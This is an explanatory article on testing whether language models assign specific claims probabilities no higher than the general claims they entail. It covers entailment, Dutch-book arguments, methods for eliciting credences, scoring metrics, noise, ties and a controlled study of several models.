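# Do Language Models Give Specific Claims Lower Probabilities Than the General Claims They Entail?

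## Why a more specific claim cannot be more probable

A language model is a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It will give a probability for almost any claim a user types in, and people ask for the chance of a recession, a diagnosis or an election result. A single answer is hard to check, because if a model gives an event 40% and the event happens, 40% may still have been a sensible estimate. Answers about several related claims are easier to check, because they should be logically consistent with each other.

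Take three claims about a coming election:

- She wins.
- She wins by at least 1% of the vote.
- She wins by at least 5% of the vote.

Suppose a user asks a model for the probability of each of these claims, one at a time. Nobody can know before the vote which three numbers are right, but the second must not exceed the first, and the third must not exceed the second. Answers of 60%, 55% and 30% satisfy this rule, and so do 5%, 4% and 1%. Answering 40% to the second claim and 50% to the third breaks it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use that pair of numbers as their worked example of a forecasting system's error, and they regard such reversals as common in systems that answer each question separately.

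### Entailment and the monotonicity rule

One claim entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. She cannot win by 5% without also winning by 1%, so the 5% claim entails the 1% claim. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes this in terms of sets. Each claim has a set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a specific claim entails a general one when all of the specific claim's worlds are in the general claim's set. A nested chain is a series of claims, like the three above, in which each claim entails the more general one before it.

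The rule about probabilities follows in two lines. Let A be the specific claim and B the general one. B can be true along with A, or true without A, and these cases never overlap, so their probabilities add:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

P(B and not A) ≥ 0, therefore P(A) ≤ P(B)

Under the monotonicity rule, a claim cannot be more probable than a more general claim it entails. In the election example, the probability of a win by at least 1% equals the probability of a win by at least 5% plus the probability of a win by at least 1% but less than 5%. If a model gives 40% for a win by at least 1% and 50% for a win by at least 5%, the probability of a win between those margins would have to be minus 10%, which is impossible.

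In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) give a more everyday example. The probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. They call the principle the extension rule and consider it the most basic qualitative law of probability. It holds whether or not the events influence each other. It also holds in several rival formal theories of belief, including possibility theory and the theory of belief functions, so someone who doubts ordinary probability theory cannot easily reject the rule.

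The two claims can have equal probabilities without breaking the rule, since the cases where the general claim is true but the specific one is false may have a probability of zero, or one so small that rounding hides it. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, require the specific claim to get a strictly lower probability, reasoning that such cases always have some chance of occurring in their test material. They therefore count ties as errors, which matters when comparing their error rates with those from studies that allow ties.

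### Four ways to narrow a claim

| Way of narrowing | Broader claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | The film scores 90% or higher with critics | The film scores 95% or higher with critics |
| Earlier deadline | The bridge reopens by December | The bridge reopens by June |
| Added condition | The two countries break off relations this year | One country invades a neighbour and the two break off relations this year |
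| Narrower category | He is a teacher | He is a physical education teacher |

Thresholds are the clearest of these cases. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, treat a question about a film scoring 95% or higher as the set of all ratings from 95 upwards. Any lower cut-off gives a larger set that contains this one. Deadlines work the same way when they are phrased with "by", but not with "in". "The bridge reopens in June" and "the bridge reopens in December" are competing claims, and neither entails the other.

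An added condition must be joined with "and", not "if". "She wins if turnout is high" may well be more probable than "she wins", and a model that rates it higher has made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people drift from the "and" reading towards the "if" reading, because judging how likely an effect is given its cause comes more naturally than judging how likely the two are together. The higher conditional probability then raises their estimate. The added condition must also be plausible enough to make the test informative. Freedman and Toni discuss the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that they are also more than twice as tall validly narrows the claim, but even a weak model would put the result near zero, so the pair tests almost nothing.

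Whether one category includes another depends on how people use the words. In an early study by Tversky and Kahneman, most respondents thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. The two psychologists hesitated to call this a fallacy because respondents may have taken "teacher" to exclude physical education teachers, much as people often use "animal" to exclude insects. A language model could have picked up the same habit from human writing, so a test built on categories has to rule that out.

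### How detail can make a claim more convincing

Narrowing a claim removes ways for it to be true, but can also make it easier to believe. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and averaged 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood with that death toll, and averaged 3.1%.

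Professionals did no better. That July the same researchers questioned 115 people, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

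Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out an offsetting advantage of this design, which is that forecasters who saw only the short version had no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion".

This is probably because the invasion gives readers a way the outcome could happen, whereas the bare claim leaves them to think of one. The error can also occur without a story. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. A second group, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median estimate of 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth place. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily. The best-known case from the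 same paper, about a bank teller named Linda, relies on a personality sketch.

People misjudge some ways of making a claim more specific but not others. Tversky and Kahneman described a college runner whose best mile was 4:06 and had 96 Stanford students rank several predictions for his next race. Nobody ranked a mile under 4:00 above a mile under 4:06. But 76% ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under 4:00 above at least one of its two parts. The fast second half suggests how he might break 4:00, while a stricter number alone suggests no such explanation. Good results on thresholds may therefore be weak evidence of good results on added conditions, for people and conceivably for models too.

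### Two explanations of a model's numbers

Someone who asks a model about the future probably assumes that its answers are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, write that users perhaps implicitly trust that the forecasts come from "a coherent world model". Under this first hypothesis, the model works as if it had a set of possible situations, each with a weight, and calculated the probability of any claim by adding the weights of the situations in which the claim is true.

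The rival plausibility hypothesis is that the probability a model gives a sentence reflects how natural or typical the sentence sounds, and takes no account of the situations in which it is true. This is a reasonable suspicion about a system that learned from text, because how often people write about something doesn't reliably indicate how often it happens. Practically everyone who dies has breathed first, but *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a body of text than "a person breathing", because writers leave out the obvious.

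If the probabilities given for a nested chain of claims come from one consistent picture, they fall or stay level at each step from general to specific, no matter what detail is added or how convincing it is. This holds whether the user asks in one conversation or several. Matta and colleagues observe that the rule still applies when someone is asked whether it will rain and, on a separate occasion, whether it will rain and be cold.

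The plausibility hypothesis predicts a more uneven pattern. A win by 5% sounds somewhat less likely than a win by 1%, so the model gives it a lower probability, and the result satisfies the rule more or less by accident. But the probability may rise if the claim is narrowed to "a scandal hits her opponent in the last week and she wins by at least 1%". Violations should therefore be common where the new detail supplies a cause or fits a stereotype, and rare where it is dull or odd.

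So a chain in the right order is weak evidence for a consistent picture whenever both hypotheses predict that order. The informative chains are those in which the added detail is attractive. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation shows only that at least one of two assumptions is false, either that the model's underlying beliefs are coherent or that its reported numbers faithfully express them. Randomness in the answers would also reverse some close pairs, though it should do so about as often with dull details as with attractive ones. Yuan and colleagues treat inconsistent forecasts as a case of a general failure to maintain a coherent world model. They may be right, but a single reversed pair is not enough to show it. A model could also order probabilities correctly for margins of victory but not for scandals.

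### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

The monotonicity rule is one part of coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims turn out true, so about 40% of the claims given a probability of 40% should come true. They are accurate if they are close to what actually happened. Accuracy is often measured with the Brier score, where lower is better.

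A forecaster can have one of these and lack another. In a hypothetical town, it rains on five days out of ten, and the rain is heavy on two of those five. Three forecasters each repeat their own probabilities every morning.

| Forecaster | "It rains" | "It stays dry" | "It rains heavily" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Ben | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.22 |

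Anna is perfectly calibrated, since 12 of her 30 claims come true. She is also incoherent, because her probabilities for rain and no rain don't add up to 100%. Matta and colleagues use a similar forecaster, who always states the same overall success rate, to argue that calibration alone is too weak a test. Ben is coherent, because someone certain of heavy rain every day would give exactly his numbers, but he is wrong most of the time. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%. Carla is coherent and calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which morning to carry an umbrella. A forecaster with a rain radar would easily beat her score.

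Anna gives rain and heavy rain the same probability, so she would pass a test of that nested pair alone. Her incoherence shows only when she is also asked about a dry day. On the measure that Andrews and Sarkar use, adding questions can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it.

Coherence has a large practical advantage over the other two because researchers can check it without waiting for the outcome. For example, they can already compare a model's answers about 2027 and 2040.

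### The Dutch book

Philosophers and economists often explain what is wrong with incoherent probabilities by turning them into bets. This relies on what Filbry and colleagues call the fair-price assumption, under which someone who gives an event a probability of 40% should be willing to pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and to sell such a ticket for $40 or more.

Suppose a forecaster gives the election probabilities reported by Yuan and colleagues, 40% for a win by at least 1% and 50% for a win by at least 5%. A bookmaker sells the forecaster the ticket on a win by at least 5% for $50 and buys the ticket on a win by at least 1% from the forecaster for $40, so the forecaster is already $10 down.

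| Result | 5% ticket pays the forecaster | Forecaster pays out on the 1% ticket | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins by 5% or more | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| She wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | $0 | $100 | −$110 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The forecaster loses at least $10 whoever wins. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side at that side's own prices. If the forecaster swaps the two probabilities, so that the 1% ticket costs $50 and the 5% ticket costs $40, the same trades become an ordinary gamble, in which the forecaster gains $10 in the first and third rows and loses $90 in the second.

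According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting prices that break the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book (given limits on the bets allowed). The term "coherent" for such prices comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

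It is more disputable whether the threat of a sure loss proves anything about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can decline to bet, or may meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of the bets and guarantees the person a gain. A language model has no money to lose, and Andrews and Sarkar use the bookmaker's profit only to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen argues that the problem is in the beliefs themselves. He suggests that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is much the same sort of defect as believing P while disbelieving "P or Q", like expecting rain while denying that there will be rain or snow. Incoherent forecasts can also cause practical harm without a bookmaker. A campaign manager whose forecasts give 50% to a comfortable win and 40% to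 any win by more than 1% cannot tell which number to plan around.

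## How credences are elicited and violations measured

Researchers have to attribute credences to a language model by some procedure, such as asking it for a number, because they can't look them up directly. They then have to decide how to score a set of numbers that breaks the monotonicity rule. Both choices affect the result. For example, the same four answers can give a violation rate of 33% or 17%, depending on which pairs the researcher counts.

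### Five ways to get a number

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Some methods use only the finished text, while others use these token probabilities.

| Method | Example prompt | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | "What is the probability that she wins by at least 5%? Reply with only a number from 0 to 100." | The number in the reply |
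| Verbalized probability after reasoning | "Discuss the evidence on whether she wins by at least 5%. Then give a probability from 0 to 100 on the last line." | The number on the last line |
| Weighted average of number tokens | The same as for a verbalized probability | The average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities |
| Normalized yes/no probability | "Will she win by at least 5%? Answer yes or no." | The probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together |
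| Sampling frequency | The same yes/no prompt, asked 16 times | The share of replies that are "yes" |

Researchers usually ask about each claim in a new conversation, because answers in the same conversation can influence one another. None of these methods uses the probability that the model would write the claim, which is different from its credence that the claim is true.

Verbalized probabilities are the easiest to collect, since any chatbot will supply them. Matta and colleagues point out that taking them at face value assumes the model introspects accurately and translates the result soundly into numbers. The wording of the prompt also matters. Freedman and Toni used one that asks the model to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when unsure. They chose it because it performed best of four candidates, but it presumably pushes answers towards the middle of the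 scale, which leaves smaller gaps between related claims. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several response formats, including a whole number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". It concludes that verbalized confidence varies with the format and is not a stable property of the model.

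Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates with weights that add up to 1. One item describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol put this at 2% when asked for a single number. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Despite their apparent precision, these estimates are no substitute for five separate answers, because they all come from one reply and each can depend on those before it.

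Freedman and Toni added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt to get reasoning before the probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked for detailed reasoning followed by a probability. They had a second model extract the number because they worried that a strict output format would interfere with the reasoning. Asking for reasoning first assumes that the final number follows from the argument, and that the argument brings out considerations the model would otherwise miss.

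But when a model reasons first, it produces a separate argument for each claim. Yuan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the reasoning about a win by 1% focuses on party nominations and the reasoning about a win by 5% focuses on the economy and the polls, so the two probabilities rest on different evidence. Longer prompts are also more likely to contain mistakes. Paleka and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction to give a small probability if "it is unlikely the question resolves NO", which is backwards. The error probably doesn't mislead models, though it would be hard to be sure. The distinction between answering directly and reasoning first is also less clear now, because many recent models reason before they reply even if the prompt asks for only a number.

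Weighting the number tokens recovers information that a single reply throws away:

credence = Σ (number × probability of its token)

In an example from Freedman and Toni, the most likely tokens and their probabilities were 95 (80.3%), 90 (17.9%), 98 (1.0%), 85 (0.7%) and 80 (0.1%). The weighted average is 94, whereas the reply would usually have been 95. Using the average as the model's credence assumes that the spread over numbers reflects uncertainty about the right number, and not just a tendency to write some numbers more than others. The method also requires the likely tokens to be numbers. Freedman and Toni could not use it on smaller models, which did not reliably reply with a number alone.

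Some models write numbers one digit at a time. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, therefore average over each digit separately:

credence in % = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

They acknowledge that the second digit depends on the first, and accept the approximation because the first digit supplies most of the value. But the error can be large enough to reverse the order of two nested claims with close probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 39 or 41, so the correct average is 40. The first digit contributes 35 on average. If the model writes 39, the second digit is certain to be 9 and the method gives 44. If it writes 41, the method gives 36. Either way, the error is four points. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Always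 Tell Me The Odds* by training a model with one special token for each interval of the probability scale and averaging over those tokens.

A normalized yes/no probability needs no numbers from the model at all:

credence = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The division removes the probability of every other reply. Yuan and colleagues, who obtain their final forecasts this way, say this probability is typically negligible. When it isn't negligible, the result can mislead. A model that gives 2% to "yes", 1% to "no" and 97% to openings such as "It depends" would get a credence of 67%.

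The formula also assumes that the model has no general preference for either word. A preference for "yes" would raise the probability of every claim in a chain, so it should affect calibration more than the order of the claims. Written reasoning is a bigger problem, because after a page of argument that ends with "so she will probably win", the next token may be almost certain to be "yes", however much doubt the argument expressed. Yuan and colleagues turn off written reasoning for this step. Many researchers cannot use token probabilities at all, because some companies do not release them. Merdjanovska and colleagues give OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples.

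A sampling frequency requires only the model's replies. If 12 of 16 are "yes", the estimated credence is 75%. For open questions, Matta and colleagues group 16 answers by meaning and take the share that agree. This assumes what they call "sampling faithfulness", meaning that a model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. There is no general reason to expect this. Someone who is 70% sure that the answer is "yes" and wants to be right as often as possible will say "yes" every time, for a frequency of 100%. The frequency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. With only 16 replies per claim, it is also imprecise. If a model says "yes" to the general claim 55% of the time and to the specific claim 50% of the time, chance alone will reverse the two in about a third of such tests.

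These methods are not interchangeable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence it stated. No method is clearly the best, either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours verbalized confidence, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among samples. It adds that the ranking can depend on how the methods are compared, even for the same answers. A violation rate therefore applies to a model and an elicitation method together, since another method might give the same model a different rate.

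### Scoring a chain

Suppose one of these methods gives the following credences for a chain of four claims, from the most general to the most specific:

0.70, 0.45, 0.55, 0.20

These could be the chances that a candidate wins at all, by at least 1%, by at least 5% and by at least 10%. The two middle numbers are in the wrong order.

The simplest score is the share of pairs violated:

share = (pairs in which the specific claim has the higher credence) / (pairs tested)

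One of the three adjacent links is violated, a rate of 33%. But each claim also entails the claims further up the chain, which makes six pairs, so a researcher who counts them all will report 17%. Neither rate depends on the size of the violation, so a reversal of one point counts as much as a reversal of fifty.

Yuan and colleagues measure size with the mean shortfall over adjacent links. With k claims, numbered from the most general to the most specific, it is:

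mean shortfall = Σ max(0, pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) / (k − 1)

Links in the right order contribute zero, so the example scores (0 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.033. Dividing by the number of links stops long chains from scoring worse just because they are long, but it also means that easy links reduce the effect of a violation. Adding ten more claims at the bottom of the chain, all in the right order, would lower the score to 0.008.

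### The logarithmic market

Two other scores measure how much money a bookmaker could extract with a Dutch book. Both restrict trading, because a bookmaker who could trade without limit at fixed prices would make an infinite profit. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which trading moves a claim's price. A trader who moves a price from a to b receives log b − log a if the claim is true, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it is false, where log is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, whichever claims turn out to be true.

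Paleka and colleagues derive a formula for two claims with the same meaning, and calculate the score for nested claims numerically. The same formula in fact holds for a violated nested pair. Let p be the credence in the specific claim and q the credence in the general one, with p > q. A trader who moves both prices to a common value r makes one of three profits:

- Both claims are true: 2 log r − log p − log q
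- Both claims are false: 2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) − log(1 − q)
- Only the general claim is true: log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) + log r − log q

The trader chooses r so that the profit is the same whether both claims are true or both are false. Setting those two expressions equal gives:

r / (1 − r) = √(pq) / √((1 − p)(1 − q))

r = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Putting this r into the profit when both claims are true gives:

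2 log r − log(pq) = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

The trader makes more than this if only the general claim is true. Since r lies between q and p, the trader has lowered the price of the specific claim, which is false, and raised the price of the general claim, which is true, and so gains on both.

No other trade can guarantee more. Suppose a trader believes that both claims are true with probability r and both false otherwise. Under logarithmic payments, traders maximize their expected profit by moving prices to match their beliefs, so this trader does best by moving both prices to r, which earns the amount above. Any other trade earns no more on average across the two outcomes, so it cannot earn more in both. If p is no greater than q, the pair breaks no rule and the score is zero.

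For 0.55 and 0.45, r is 0.50 and the score is −2 log(2 × √0.2475), or about 0.010. The other two claims in the chain don't change either value, because 0.70, 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 is already in order.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the score reaches 0.01, a threshold they chose to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. In the middle of the scale, the specific claim's probability must exceed the general claim's by about ten points to count. Near the bottom, 4% for the specific claim and 1% for the general one is enough.

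### The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and cap the total stake instead. A stake of b on a claim with credence p costs b × p and pays b if the claim is true, and a negative stake is a bet against the claim. Their score is the solution of a linear program, a type of maximization problem that standard software solves exactly:

maximize t

subject to Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every possible outcome j

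and Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A chain of four claims has only five possible outcomes, because a specific claim can't be true unless all the more general ones are.

In the example, the bookmaker does best by buying half a unit of the general claim at 0.45 and selling half a unit of the specific claim at 0.55. If both claims are true or both are false, the payouts cancel and the bookmaker keeps half the price difference, or 0.05. If only the general claim is true, the bookmaker gains 0.55. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.05 per unit staked.

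Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single number. Moving 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.50 makes the chain coherent and changes each number by 0.05. For a nested chain on its own, the score is half the largest reversal between any two claims, adjacent or not.

The table compares the example with a second chain whose reversal is also ten points but lies near zero.

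| Score | 0.70, 0.45, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.02, 0.12, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent links violated | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Mean shortfall | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Logarithmic arbitrage | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Profit per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The second chain counts as worse only under the logarithmic market. That seems right for rare events, where an answer of 12% instead of 2% makes an event look six times as likely.

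The linear program finds faults that the monotonicity rule misses. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The broad range has a higher probability than either half, as the monotonicity rule requires, but the halves add up to only 78.33%. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit of 0.011 by staking a third of a unit on each of the three claims.

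### How many violations noise can produce

A model can give different answers to the same question. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model isn't completely flawed just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another. But this kind of variation will sometimes reverse the order of two claims whose probabilities are close.

Suppose a model's average answers to two nested claims are in the right order, with a gap of d between them. Each single answer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of s√2, so the probability of a reversal is:

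violation rate = Φ(−d / (s√2))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the gap and the error are both five points, the rate is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. A study that asks each question once could report violations in almost a quarter of its pairs even if the model's average answers put every pair in the right order.

Counting only reversals of more than ten points lowers the rate to Φ(−0.15 / (0.05√2)), or 1.7%, but the test then misses small, real violations. With the same noise, it would detect a true five-point reversal only 24% of the time.

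Paleka and colleagues also use a score with an allowance for noise built in. For a pair in the wrong order it is:

(p − q) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001)

They count a violation when this score exceeds 0.129, so the worked chain, which scores 0.142, is a violation. The test compares the model with a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would rarely exceed 0.129 by chance. The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is and does not estimate how noisy any particular model is.

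To find that out, researchers have to ask the same question several times. Averaging the answers also divides the error by the square root of their number. With five answers per claim, the 24% in the example falls to 6%. Andrews and Sarkar ran each question five times on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. They conclude that randomness is not the main source of that model's incoherence.

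Researchers can average a model's answers across runs before scoring them, or score each run and average the scores. Suppose a model gives the general claim 0.50 and the specific claim 0.40 on one run, then 0.44 and 0.48 on the next. The averages are 0.47 and 0.44. The specific claim is lower, as it should be, so the guaranteed profit is zero. Scoring each run separately gives profits of 0 and 0.02, which average 0.01. Freedman and Toni average five answers before scoring, which suits the question of what a model believes overall. Andrews and Sarkar normally score each run, which is closer to what someone who asks only once will see.

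Repeating a prompt doesn't remove errors caused by its wording, because an odd phrase affects every repeat in the same way. Researchers also have to paraphrase the claims to detect these errors.

### Ties and round numbers

Models strongly favour certain numbers, which produces ties. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Three numbers accounted for between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence ratings when classifying a dataset of film reviews as positive or negative, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Both studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers, most of which were right, so forecasts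 of uncertain events probably spread out more. But Wang and colleagues describe probability estimates in general as coarse and biased towards common numbers.

Rounding can hide the difference between two probabilities or exaggerate it, but it can't reverse their order. If a model rounds everything to the nearest five points, a true gap of two points will disappear 60% of the time. But if random error leaves the general claim at 62.4% and the specific one at 62.6%, the model reports 60% and 65%, and a 0.2-point difference becomes a five-point violation.

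The treatment of ties can decide the result. A model that answers 50% to everything has a violation rate of 0% under a weak rule, which requires the specific claim's probability to be no higher than the general claim's, and 100% under a strict rule, which requires it to be lower. Under the strict rule, which Freedman and Toni use, a model that rounds to the nearest 5% can fail because the real difference is only half a point, and rounding is a milder fault than getting the order wrong. Under the weak rule, which Yuan et al. and Paleka et al. use, a model whose scores are all near 100% will pass almost any test. Reporting how many pairs are correctly ordered, tied and reversed would be more informative.

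Researchers can also try to reduce ties. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, so rounding in the answer format can account for at most 0.00005 of profit per unit staked, although a model can still give a rounded number such as 0.3500. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted digits by their probabilities, which raised the number of different values on the film reviews from eight to 630. A coarser scale would probably produce more ties, since a scale from 0 to 20 has only 21 values for a chain of close claims. However, Dai and Wang found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on that scale than on one from 0 to 100.

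### Checking that one claim entails the other

A reversed pair counts against a model only if the specific claim, as worded, entails the general one. Andrews and Sarkar guarantee this by building their claims from numerical ranges of share returns. When a language model writes the claims, as in the other forecasting studies, someone has to check that the entailment holds.

Paleka and colleagues use another language model to check whether the first claim in each pair entails the second, and they give it examples of pairs to reject. In one example, the first claim is that at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by then. The second follows from the first only with the added assumption that the world's population will be at least 6 billion. The model must also reject pairs of claims that mean the same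 thing, and pairs in which the second claim is merely vaguer than the first.

Even the prompt's examples of entailment can be doubtful. It presents "A computer can receive emails" as entailing that the computer is connected to the internet, yet an office network can deliver email without an outside connection. Small discrepancies between a question's title and its detailed criteria also cause trouble. One of the questions Paleka and colleagues reproduce is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its criteria allow a landing up to the end of December 2030. A landing in June 2030 would count under the criteria but not under the title. If a researcher paired this question with one about a landing by June 2030, a model could break the rule by relying on the title.

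Freedman and Toni read every generated claim and corrected the faulty ones. Yuan and colleagues had too many to read them all, so they used a language model, which approved 1,562 of the 1,587 nested chains written for their test set. The researchers then read 50 of the approved chains, found no errors, and calculated with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.8% of the approved chains are faulty. This bound is reassuring if a model violates the rule in a quarter of its chains, but much less so if it violates the rule in one chain out of twenty.

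## Controlled tests with narrower and broader claims

A direct way to test the monotonicity rule is to take a claim, write a narrower and a broader version of it, and ask a model about all three. Freedman and Toni ran this kind of test on models from 2024.

### Claims with a narrower and a broader version

The researchers needed claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for claims with a specified chance of being true, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. They collected 800 claims using a plain prompt and three variations, which told the model to pose as an expert, to write historical claims or to write scientific ones. They compared the text to remove near-duplicates, but kept claims that made the same point in different words, since models sometimes react to wording. They also removed claims to which nobody could sensibly assign a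 probability, which left 517.

GPT-4o then wrote a narrower version, a broader version and a negation of each claim, following examples the researchers had written. The examples had to show how much to narrow a claim because there is no standard amount. After correcting the faulty versions by hand, the researchers used 117 claims to choose a prompt and kept 400 for the test.

Five of the seven models were small enough to download and run: Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, and Mistral's Mixtral. The researchers compressed these five to save computing power, which may have made the models less accurate. The other two were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The researchers tested GPT-4o on only 100 of the 400 claims because of the expense.

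One of the four elicitation methods asks the model for a number alone, another asks for a number after step-by-step reasoning, and a third averages the most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the fourth, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then an argument for and an argument against each of those. It rates the strength of all six arguments and of the claim itself, and a formula combines the seven ratings into one probability.

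The table shows the percentage of pairs in the right order. In each cell, the first number is for original claims paired with their narrower versions, and the second is for those paired with their broader versions.

| Model | Number alone | Reasoning first | Debate | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 / 72.5 | 56.5 / 71.2 | 58.2 / 75.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 / 74.8 | 61.5 / 78.5 | 59.8 / 74.5 | – |
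| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.8 / 73.8 | 51.5 / 73.0 | 51.4 / 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 45.2 / 51.5 | 46.2 / 54.5 | 50.0 / 50.7 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8 / 78.8 | 59.8 / 77.5 | 55.0 / 77.0 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7 / 77.1 | 61.0 / 76.7 | 69.2 / 83.5 | 71.2 / 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.0 / 74.0 | 66.0 / 79.0 | 62.0 / 82.0 | 76.0 / 83.0 |
| Average | 58.4 / 71.8 | 57.6 / 72.9 | 58.2 / 72.6 | – |

On average, the models gave about 58% of the narrower versions a lower probability than the original claim, and about 72% of the broader versions a higher one. Freedman and Toni conclude that having models reason before they answer helps somewhat, especially with smaller models. Their figures give this little support, since one average rises by only about a percentage point and the other falls by about the same amount.

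These tests count a tie as a failure, so subtracting the accuracies from 100% gives only an upper limit on the violation rate. If the models failed on 42% of the narrower versions, they reversed the order in at most 42% of those pairs, and perhaps far fewer. Averaging five answers removes some ties but not all. In the one set of token probabilities that Freedman and Toni print, the number 95 has a probability of 80%. At the sampling settings they used, this rises to about 90%, so more than half of the time all five answers would be 95. Two claims with this distribution of answers would tie in about 45% of tests.

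Gemma also seems to have often given both claims in a pair the same number. When it gave a number alone, it ordered 45% of the pairs correctly on the narrower versions, below the 50% expected from random ordering. It could have reversed more than half of the pairs, but frequent ties are more likely.

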